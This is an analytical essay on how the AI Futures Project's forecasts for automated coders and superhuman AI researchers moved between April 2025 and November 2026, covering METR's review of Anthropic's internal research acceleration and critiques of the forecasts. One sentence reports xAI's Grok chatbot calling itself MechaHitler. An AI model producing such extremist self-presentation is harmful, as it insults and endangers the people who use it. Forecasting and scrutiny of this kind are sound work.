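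With Kokotajlo's settings, all three methods gave similar dates for an AC. Lifland and colleagues called this "a somewhat encouraging sign" that their forecasts were robust. Kokotajlo wrote that the methods had reached the same answer independently, since he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates. The agreement made him slightly more confident. He also considered a comparison between the scenario's pace and real events, which pointed to mid-2027, and moved his forecast one month earlier.

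The three methods are only partly independent, because each supplies the AI Futures Model with just the effective compute that an automated coder (AC) requires. The model then converts that requirement into a date using the same assumptions about chips, staff and how much AI helps with research. If spending on chips slows sooner than the forecasters expect, all three dates will be too early, even though they will still agree with one another.

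Each method also needs a guess that nobody can check yet. The time-horizon and revenue methods need the horizon or revenue that goes with having just built an AC, and the uplift method needs an estimate of how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, including the ones that AI can't do yet. The forecasters conceded that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their numbers. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen what the simple uplift model produced before he set his uplift parameters. Even without seeing any results, someone who had expected an AC around 2028 for years could find some values more natural than others.

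The forecasters' final medians are a better test of whether the data determine the date. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030, although all three used the same methods and had seen the same evidence. Part of the gap comes from adjustments outside the model, since Lifland added time for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. But if the data determined the date, the three forecasters should agree about as closely as one person's three methods do.

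The agreement between the methods is some evidence for the date, because test results, staff surveys and company accounts are different records. If revenue had been growing slowly, the revenue method would probably have given a much later date. Using different records also gives some protection against a fault in any one of them, such as METR's shortage of long tasks. That protection is weaker for uplift and revenue, because the forecasters took the growth rates for both largely from Anthropic. An exceptional year at that company could make both methods give a date that is too early.

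## The scenario checked against events, and the November 2026 reversal

Kokotajlo's August forecast also considered how closely real events were following the story. This comparison doesn't require guessing what time horizon or revenue corresponds to an Automated Coder (AC). Since *AI 2027* gives figures for particular months, the forecasters could check them once those months had passed and stretch the rest of the timeline to match the actual pace. Lifland reported the results for 2025 early in 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

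### The grades for 2025

For each number in the story, the forecasters estimated a pace, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The story's leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI was worth that much in October. The rise took six months instead of two, so the pace was about a third.

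| Quantity | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | A central run of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
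| AI's speedup of software research | Rising towards 1.9x at the end of 2026 | Well behind |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly on pace, though perhaps not for the largest training run |

The forecasters averaged the paces within each category and then across the categories. This gave results between 58% and 66%, which they summarized as 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and their main uncertainty is what a given amount of computing power can achieve. That is a fair reason, but the 65% is rough because the choice of averaging method can move the result by almost 20 points.

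The time horizon comparison is also weak because its result depends on which curve is used. Progress in METR's measurements matched the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but was only 0.66 times as fast as the erroneous curve that the authors first put on their website. The scenario is vague enough about time horizons that either curve could represent it.

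The scenario's least accurate prediction was how much AI would speed up research. The forecasters wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate for early 2025 had therefore been too high, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had once believed for early 2025. This put the speedup, which drives the scenario's plot, most of a year behind the group's original estimate.

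The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, on the forecasters' own scoring, the speedup was only 17% of what the scenario called for. The 65% came mostly from things that don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The forecasters replied that the leading companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's figure, and that revenue does reflect real usefulness. For 2025, the blog's argument is stronger. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the scenario's acceleration depends on AI being useful to a few hundred researchers.

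Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025 predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by about half.

The story's descriptions held up better than its numbers. It described AI agents in mid-2025 that looked impressive in demonstrations, failed unpredictably and still found paying users among programmers, which the forecasters judged broadly accurate. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap looked more like zero to two. They had also expected no incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but then xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. Users had provoked part of that behaviour, so the forecasters counted it only as a possible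 miss. They admitted that some passages earned little credit because they described methods that companies were already using in April 2025.

### From a pace to a date

The forecasters wrote that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's speed, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place over 2027. They seem to have measured from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to the start of 2027, two months before the superhuman coder arrives in the scenario. That is 21 months, and 21 / 0.65 is about 32 months, which ends in December 2027. For the end of the takeoff, April 2025 to December 2027 is 32 months, and 32 / 0.65 is about 49 months, which ends in May 2029.

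By July 2026 the forecasters thought progress was closer to 75% of the scenario's pace. In August they gave a range of 70 to 90% and used it to predict the superhuman coder for mid-2027. The table shows the dates that result from simply stretching the scenario's timeline, to the nearest month.

| Pace | Counting to January 2027 | Counting to March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | March 2028 |
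| 70% | October 2027 | January 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | June 2027 |

At 75% of the scenario's pace, a milestone set for March 2027 would arrive in November 2027, not mid-2027. Mid-2027 fits better if the forecasters again counted to the start of the takeoff, which gives August.

The other way to reach a date of about July 2027 is to assume that events match the scenario's pace from July 2026 on. At 75% of that pace, the 15 months from April 2025 to July 2026 would cover only about 11 months of the story, up to its March 2026. The superhuman coder arrives a year after that in the story, which would put its real arrival in about July 2027. But a pace of 75% so far gives no reason to expect events to stop falling behind.

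These dates do not account for slower growth in computing power and research staff. When the forecasters adjusted the 65% dates for this, the predicted takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, about six months later at the start of the range and a year later at the end.

Stretching the scenario's timeline also wrongly treats its months as interchangeable. AI's help accounts for little of the progress in the 2025 chapters but almost all of it in 2027. The pace in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the pace in 2027, particularly since AI's help was furthest behind schedule. The forecasters seem to have seen this, as they guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

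### Anthropic's figures on its own research

Better evidence of how much AI was helping had to come from inside a company. Anthropic had supplied some, but outsiders had reason to be wary of it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report in which the company rated the danger from automated research as very low, and concluded that it had not adequately supported the claim.

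In September Anthropic published a graph of how much of its AI research Claude was doing, sorted by degree of automation. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Rating errors alone would be unlikely to explain so steep a rise, but people still supervised the work Claude led, and the 26% does not measure how much Claude sped up the company.

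### What METR found

METR tried to measure the speed itself. It worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. thezvi quotes METR's list of what it could see in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency gains, counts of merged code, staff surveys, and spending on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but Anthropic excluded the most sensitive topics from the interviews.

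The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

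The 1.4 figure deserves more attention than it got. If the whole field sped up less than Anthropic did, part of Anthropic's gain may have come from catching up with or overtaking its rivals, which it can't keep doing at the same rate.

The result also depends heavily on models that nobody outside the company can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's safety reports on released models had given lower figures, at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and then 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate. The newest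 models rule this out, but there are few of them and outsiders can't test them.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. It guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration came from AI doing research work, and stressed that the number was very uncertain. It also thought that other causes had contributed substantially to the speedup of late 2025.

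Those other causes need not involve automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such a method can raise scores quickly for a year or two, which looks much like the start of a feedback loop on a graph.

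Anthropic's staff gave far larger figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

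Applying Kokotajlo's August method to the polls shows why he can't take them literally. Staff reported a 4x speedup in April, so the extra speed (the multiplier minus one) rose from 3 to 11 in about six months, doubling every 3.2 months. At that rate, the speedup would reach his target of 20x in about two and a half months, and an Automated Coder would arrive in January 2027. But METR found in its interviews that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

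METR also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it saw more data.

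### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could then disclose that something was missing and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important questions, including why AI gets so much of the credit.

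Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give competitors instructions for going faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

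Some facts make METR's judgement easier to trust. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It had criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, and by thezvi's account its team had not expected to find much acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration. However, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, and investors might well welcome news of rapid progress, though regulators might not.

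### A speedup the forecasters' model had almost ruled out

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. A SAR is an AI that a company would rather rely on than on the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had said, when introducing its August forecasts, that its timelines had hardly changed.

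The new post starts from one number. The forecasters took METR's report to imply that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, which is roughly what METR's figures give:

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72$$

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026 at under 4%.

Making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger gain than making employees work 1.7 times as fast, because faster employees still have to wait for experiments.

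The forecasters put reality five months ahead of the scenario. The size of that lead depends on how one converts the story's multipliers, which apply only to algorithms, into an overall pace of progress. If algorithms account for half of progress, an overall pace of 1.7 corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of 2.4. In the story the multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so it reaches 2.4 around the start of 2027, and the lead is about two months. Giving algorithms less weight would make the lead longer. Either way, events were now slightly ahead of the scenario on this measure, though the scenario had looked too fast for most of the time since its publication.

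The figure of 1.7 is a middle value, and the forecasts are sensitive to it. The forecasters also considered a case in which AI's contribution was 1.2 in May 2026. The table holds that starting point and METR's 80% fixed and varies the overall acceleration within METR's range.

| Overall acceleration at Anthropic | Pace due to AI | Time for AI's extra speed to double since May |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 23 months |
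| 1.5 | 1.40 | 6 months |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 3 months |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2 months |

The top row shows almost no change between May and November, and the bottom row shows an explosion already under way. Neither would have surprised METR.

### The routes to a superhuman researcher

Lifland and colleagues dated the SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for an SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the growth of research taste | July or September 2027 | AI's taste keeps rising at the recent rate |
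| Extending staff reports of their own speedup | Mid-2028 | Reported speedup grows exponentially |
| Extending Anthropic's automation graph | Late 2027 | The shares keep moving as they have |
| Extending the research speedup gained per index point | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more than the last |
| Tom Davidson's simple takeoff model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone sets off runaway progress |
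| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x | February 2027 | The model's structure is right |

The first method extends the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line. It gives two dates, one using single values for the inputs and one allowing for uncertainty in them. The method assumes no further acceleration. If the past year's pace continues, AIs reach the level of the best researchers before the end of 2027. This makes it the most cautious of the methods that give early dates, but it relies on placing AIs on a scale of human taste, and nobody has measured where they stand on it.

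The method based on staff reports gives the latest date, even though it starts from the most optimistic evidence. Lifland and colleagues thought the reports might be too optimistic and the assumption of exponential growth too cautious. These two errors would partly cancel, but nobody knows how large either one is.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extended the same automation graph and expected Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The date again depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 100% in about February 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points passes 95% in about March 2027. The share of tasks can also be misleading, because the tasks AI takes on last are probably the hardest.

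**Speedup per index point.** The forecasters reasoned that each point AI gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index must recently have been adding more to the speed of research than the last, and they extrapolated the growth in that contribution. If the staff's reports of their speedup over time are accurate, an SAR arrives in December 2027. If there was no meaningful automation 12 months ago, the growth was steeper and the date moves to July. Because the method extrapolates how fast a rate is growing from about a year of data, a small error at either end changes the result a lot.

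Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, with an SAR on the way, but only if better software can drive runaway progress by itself. In the group's own December 2025 model, only 38% of simulated runs had a comparable explosion driven by taste alone.

For the filtered model, the forecasters ran the AI Futures Model many times with its settings unchanged and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of these runs reach an SAR by February 2027, three months after the post appeared. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than the growth in most of the runs that met the first condition.

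Filtering a model's runs to keep those that match a surprising event is sound if the model is right and only its settings are uncertain. The few runs that survive have unusual combinations of settings. But an event with less than a 4% chance under the model is also evidence against the model. If Anthropic sped up because of something the equations leave out, the surviving runs reproduce the speedup through the wrong mechanism and then project it forward.

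One detail suggests this has happened. In the median surviving run, AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026 and has to match the best researchers' taste five months later. METR had just found that AI was mostly assisting people. In McCandlish's summary, METR's view was that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

The forecasters did not adopt February 2027 as their forecast, but all of them thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They acknowledged possible errors in the modelling, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

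### Why the model missed the speedup

Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations in the model's settings and structure. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates was how the model treats coding just short of an Automated Coder.

The December model's equations show why it is reasonable to suspect that stage. The table is calculated with the middle value for the effect of unlimited coding labour, no change in research taste, and half of all progress attributed to algorithms.

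| Speed of coding with AI | Speed of algorithmic research | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (Kokotajlo's August estimate) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff, April) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 12x (Anthropic's staff, October) | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 15x | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 20x (Kokotajlo's target for an AC) | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Kokotajlo's August estimate implied that AI would be adding about 10% to the pace of progress. To reach METR's figure through coding alone, engineers would need to work about 15 times as fast. That is close to what the staff reported and not far from the point at which Kokotajlo expected engineers to become dispensable.

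There are a few ways to reconcile the evidence. The polls may be roughly right, in which case the August forecast started from far too low a speedup and an AC is near. AI may instead be helping with much more than coding, for example by suggesting experiments or analysing results, which the model represents only through research taste. Or METR's 1.7 may be too high, because the index overstates progress or because other causes explain more of it. The first explanation strongly supports the 2027 forecast, the second supports it fairly well, and the third barely supports it. METR's unpublished evidence might help to settle which is right.

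### Doubts about 2027

Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to both reports, thought the forecasters had moved in the right direction but too far. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slowed development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028. His main reason was that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates greatly change when things happen. He also complained that people were reacting to news they should already have absorbed, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

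That complaint raises a question about how much the November forecasts add to METR's report. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also said in talks that month that he expected very rapid progress within a year. The agreement among these people is weaker corroboration than it looks, because most of them were reacting to the same redacted document. Lifland and colleagues named it as the biggest influence on their change of view.

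Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, doubts that AI's help can sustain itself. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, an essay from September 2026, estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger merely to keep itself going. Suppose that a gain of one unit in AI's ability speeds up research enough to bring a further gain of 0.2 units, which brings another 0.04, and so on. The total is

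$$1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.2} = 1.25$$

If each gain in progress produces a further gain 0.1 times as large, the total is 1.11 times the original gain. A loop five to ten times too weak to sustain itself adds roughly 11 to 25% to progress and then fades. If each further gain were at least as large as the one before, the total would have no limit. In July, METR published a note on a paper that its researcher Tom Cunningham had worked on. The paper models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration. Naam wrote that he could be wrong, since forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and that he wanted better data.

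METR's findings don't refute Naam. They concern how much AI speeds up research now, and diminishing returns can still make a large boost fade, as the forecasters' May 2025 correction assumed. But AI's contribution seems to have grown quickly, which counts against his view. A weak feedback loop would not by itself produce a rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, though a one-time improvement in how people use AI could explain it.

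In a later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam criticized the benchmarks using data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. He found that AIs complete much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend or the scenario would suggest. The length of tasks that OpenAI's AIs could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either predicted, and the gap was widening.

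Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers a partial explanation. It estimated that AI's 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it estimated that the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that gap did not seem to be growing quickly. Both sources find that AI does worse on real work than on benchmarks, but they differ on whether the gap is growing.

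This is the most serious objection to the November forecasts. METR's 1.9 applies to well-specified tasks, and its index covers things that are easy to check. A superhuman researcher has to choose which experiments are worth running, which is neither well specified nor easy to check. FutureSearch called this obstacle feedback loops in 2025. If progress on messy work is as slow as Naam finds, doubling the index's growth does not bring an SAR twice as close.

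Naam's case is limited, however, because he used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Anthropic had not released any data of comparable detail. OpenAI's agents could improve slowly at ordinary internal work while Anthropic's research speeds up. OpenAI's own target was later than the forecasters' dates. It was aiming for an AI researcher able to advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

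### Evidence after November

McCandlish had promised Anthropic's own analysis of its speed within weeks, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to what its models can do. After reading the report and the policy, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A company analysis that directly addressed her view and restored some of the removed evidence would test METR's 80% figure better than further extrapolation.

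By early December, OpenAI had proposed a different measure, publishing the perplexity of its base models over time and suggesting that it could help the industry track and pace progress, thezvi reported in *AI #197*. A base model has been trained to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant or a programmer. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts, so a lower number is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing among eight equally likely options.

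The measure has an advantage over Anthropic's index, because a company can test old and new models on the same text without choosing which tasks count. It would also show an acceleration that began in the base models. But it leaves out later training, including the training on long tasks that Kwa and colleagues suggested might explain the faster growth in time horizons since 2024. If AI is mainly helping companies improve later training, perplexity could fall at its usual rate while models' research ability rises much faster.

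## How the predicted date moved, April 2025 to November 2026

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the forecasters predicted dates for three different milestones, so forecasts published in different months often refer to different events. The table lists the medians of the forecasters' final judgements, not the models' outputs.

| Month of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
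| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (SC) | – | 2030 | Jurkovic 2028, FutureSearch 2033 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | End of 2028 | About 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 2027 | 2027 | Halstead 2027 |

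In April 2025 Lifland chose a later date than either of his models gave, partly because other forecasting methods mostly pointed to later dates. The 80% intervals were wide, running from 2026 to after 2050 for Lifland, 2026 to 2040 for Jurkovic, and 2027 to after 2050 for FutureSearch. Every date Lifland has given since falls inside his original interval. That is partly to his credit, but later dates were also likely to fall inside an interval of more than 24 years.

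FutureSearch (2025) later described its forecast as about three times longer than the others'. Counting from April 2025, its median was about eight years away, Jurkovic's about three and Lifland's about five. The description is roughly right for Jurkovic's forecast but overstates the gap with Lifland's.

### Dates that can be compared

In April 2025, Lifland's date for the superhuman coder was 2030. In January 2026, his date for the AC, an easier milestone, was early 2032. In the December 2025 model with his settings, the AC comes more than a year before the superhuman coder, so his date for the superhuman coder had moved roughly three years later.

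Kokotajlo's August and November 2026 forecasts both give dates in 2027, but for different milestones. The August date is for an AC, and the November date is for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which he had expected around the end of 2028. His SAR date therefore moved at least a year earlier, and Lifland's moved about three years earlier. Since an SAR must also qualify as an AC, Lifland's new forecast implies an AC by the end of 2027, at least two years earlier than he had expected in August.

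The longest series of forecasts for a single milestone covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the forecasters define here as a TED-AI. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's medians up to January 2026. The April 2026 figures come from subtracting the year and a half by which they said their dates had moved earlier.

| Month of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
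|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland treated a year with no month as the middle of that year, so his apparent move from 2035 to January 2035 is due to rounding. By the same convention, Kokotajlo's median moved about 2.5 years later between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved about 3.5 years later. The April 2026 update moved both medians 1.5 years earlier. In November all the forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028, so the median is in 2027 for those above 50% and later for those below.

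These delays are small compared with the changes of earlier years. A 2018 forecast by Kokotajlo implies a median of around 2070. He had moved to 2030 by November 2020 and to 2027 by December 2022, where he stayed for more than two years. Lifland moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. The early figures are rough because some come from a single probability on a forecasting website.

### Why the dates moved

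| When | Movement | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland's AGI date, two years later | Corrected modelling, new evidence |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo's AGI date, about 1.5 years later | Changed judgement |
| November 2025 | Lifland's AGI date, two years later | Corrected modelling |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo's AGI date, about six months later | New evidence |
| December 2025 | AC replaces SC, which makes the published date more than a year earlier | Changed milestone |
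| April 2026 | Both men's AC and AGI dates, about 1.5 years earlier | New evidence, changed judgement |
| August 2026 | Both men's AC dates, six to eight months earlier | New modelling and evidence, perhaps the changed condition |
| November 2026 | SAR dates, at least one year earlier (Kokotajlo) or about three (Lifland) | New evidence, while attention moves from AC to SAR |

Most of the 2025 delay in Lifland's predicted date came from his own models. He attributed the July change to corrections made after publication and to "downlift", the finding in METR's trial that AI had slowed experienced developers. The November change came from early results of the AI Futures Model.

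Kokotajlo relied more on judgement. In February 2025, before the scenario came out, he had moved from 2027 to 2028 because the argument about benchmarks and gaps convinced him. He suspected it convinced him only because events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had already shaped his intuitions. In August he moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. By November he thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

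A forecaster's median date also moves later as time passes without the event. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 gives a technology a 12% chance of arriving that year, 54% by the end of 2029 and 62% by the end of 2030. If 2026 passes without it, she should drop that 12% and scale up the remaining 88% to total 100%. Her median then moves from August 2029 to about the end of March 2030, almost eight months later, though she has learned nothing else. This effect was small for Lifland in 2025 because he had given less than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of that year.

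### The April 2026 update

The predicted dates had been moving later, but they moved earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April 2026. The forecasters had switched to METR's expanded set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also shortened their estimate of how long the 80% time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They did so because the trend on METR's new tasks was faster than on the old ones, the new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and they had re-examined the doubling time implied by the older results.

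Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Critics of the December model had argued that even three years was far too long.

A hand calculation shows roughly how much each change matters. It starts from a horizon of one hour, close to what METR had measured for Opus 4.6 at an 80% success rate, and leaves out AI's help with research.

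| Change | Months earlier if doublings stay constant | Months earlier if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's doubling time, 5.5 to 4 months | 19 | 11 |
| Kokotajlo's required horizon, 3 years to 1 year | 6 | 2 |
| Lifland's doubling time, 5.5 to 4.5 months | 18 | 8 |

Kokotajlo's two changes together bring the date forward by 13 to 25 months, and his median moved by about 18 months. The new doubling time accounts for most of the shift, which is reassuring because some measurements support it. Lifland's median also moved by about 18 months, although he is not reported to have changed his required horizon. If each doubling in his forecast takes less time than the last, the new doubling time accounts for less than half of his shift, and the new models' longer horizons presumably account for much of the rest.

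Kokotajlo's change to the required horizon is harder to justify because it risks counting Opus 4.6 twice. Opus 4.6 had already made the predicted date earlier by keeping METR's trend steep, and he then lowered the required horizon because of it. The forecasters had double-counted the 2024 speedup in the same way in their first forecasting model. It is still sensible to argue that if an AI that reliably handles only one-hour tasks is already so useful to programmers, full automation may need a shorter horizon than he had thought.

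The forecasters had other reasons to think progress was fast. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release, and they thought the change in how people worked might be even bigger than the change on METR's chart. Events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which by their estimate put an AC in 2028.

The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner and said so in private as well as in public. They reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be good evidence against one, so the fact that some people there expect one is slight evidence for it. This reasoning is sound, but people who work at AI companies probably expect fast progress more often than other experts do, and the forecasters noted that many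 other researchers expected later dates.

### A new condition in August

The AI Futures Project introduced its August update by saying that its timelines had become only slightly shorter, which understates the change for Kokotajlo. His median for an AC was about 27 months away in April and 15 months away in August, four and a half months later. Halstead had not published a forecast before. His model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030, and he lowered this to 60% because the model seemed too confident.

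The same update changed the assumptions behind the dates. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed no slowdown by governments or companies, no large catastrophe and no serious supply disruption, though their final judgements were supposed to account for geopolitics and the economy. Later documents implied that the forecasters were allowing for slowdowns, but in August they admitted that they "hadn't thought much about this" and that some of them had been assuming the opposite. Since then, they have based every date on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which they considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

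Whether a forecast assumes no slowdown can matter as much as the evidence. Suppose the forecaster with a median of August 2029 was assuming no slowdown, and she gives a 20% chance that governments will block the technology until after 2035. Including that chance lowers her probability of arrival by the end of 2030 from 62% to just under 50% and moves her median to early 2031. Her median is then 18 months later, as large a change as the whole April update, though her view of the technology is the same. If any of the forecasters had been allowing for slowdowns before August, dropping the allowance would have moved their dates earlier without any new evidence.

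The November forecast for an SAR is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development by much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi points out that companies or governments might slow it, which would make the dates later. A slowdown would also make the forecast nearly impossible to score, since nobody would know when the milestone would otherwise have arrived.

### What "2027" had claimed

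In November 2025 Kokotajlo posted on X that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that he now said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Newspapers covered the change after the AI Futures Model came out. The Irish Examiner reprinted the *Guardian*'s article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which opened by reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that the group now expected autonomous coding "in the early 2030s, rather than in 2027", and superintelligence in 2034.

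The early 2030s fits Lifland's median for an AC, but Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. The forecasters' earlier date of 2027 had been their modal year, not their median. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 when the scenario came out, but in January the forecasters still listed the newspaper among those that had made the wrong comparison.

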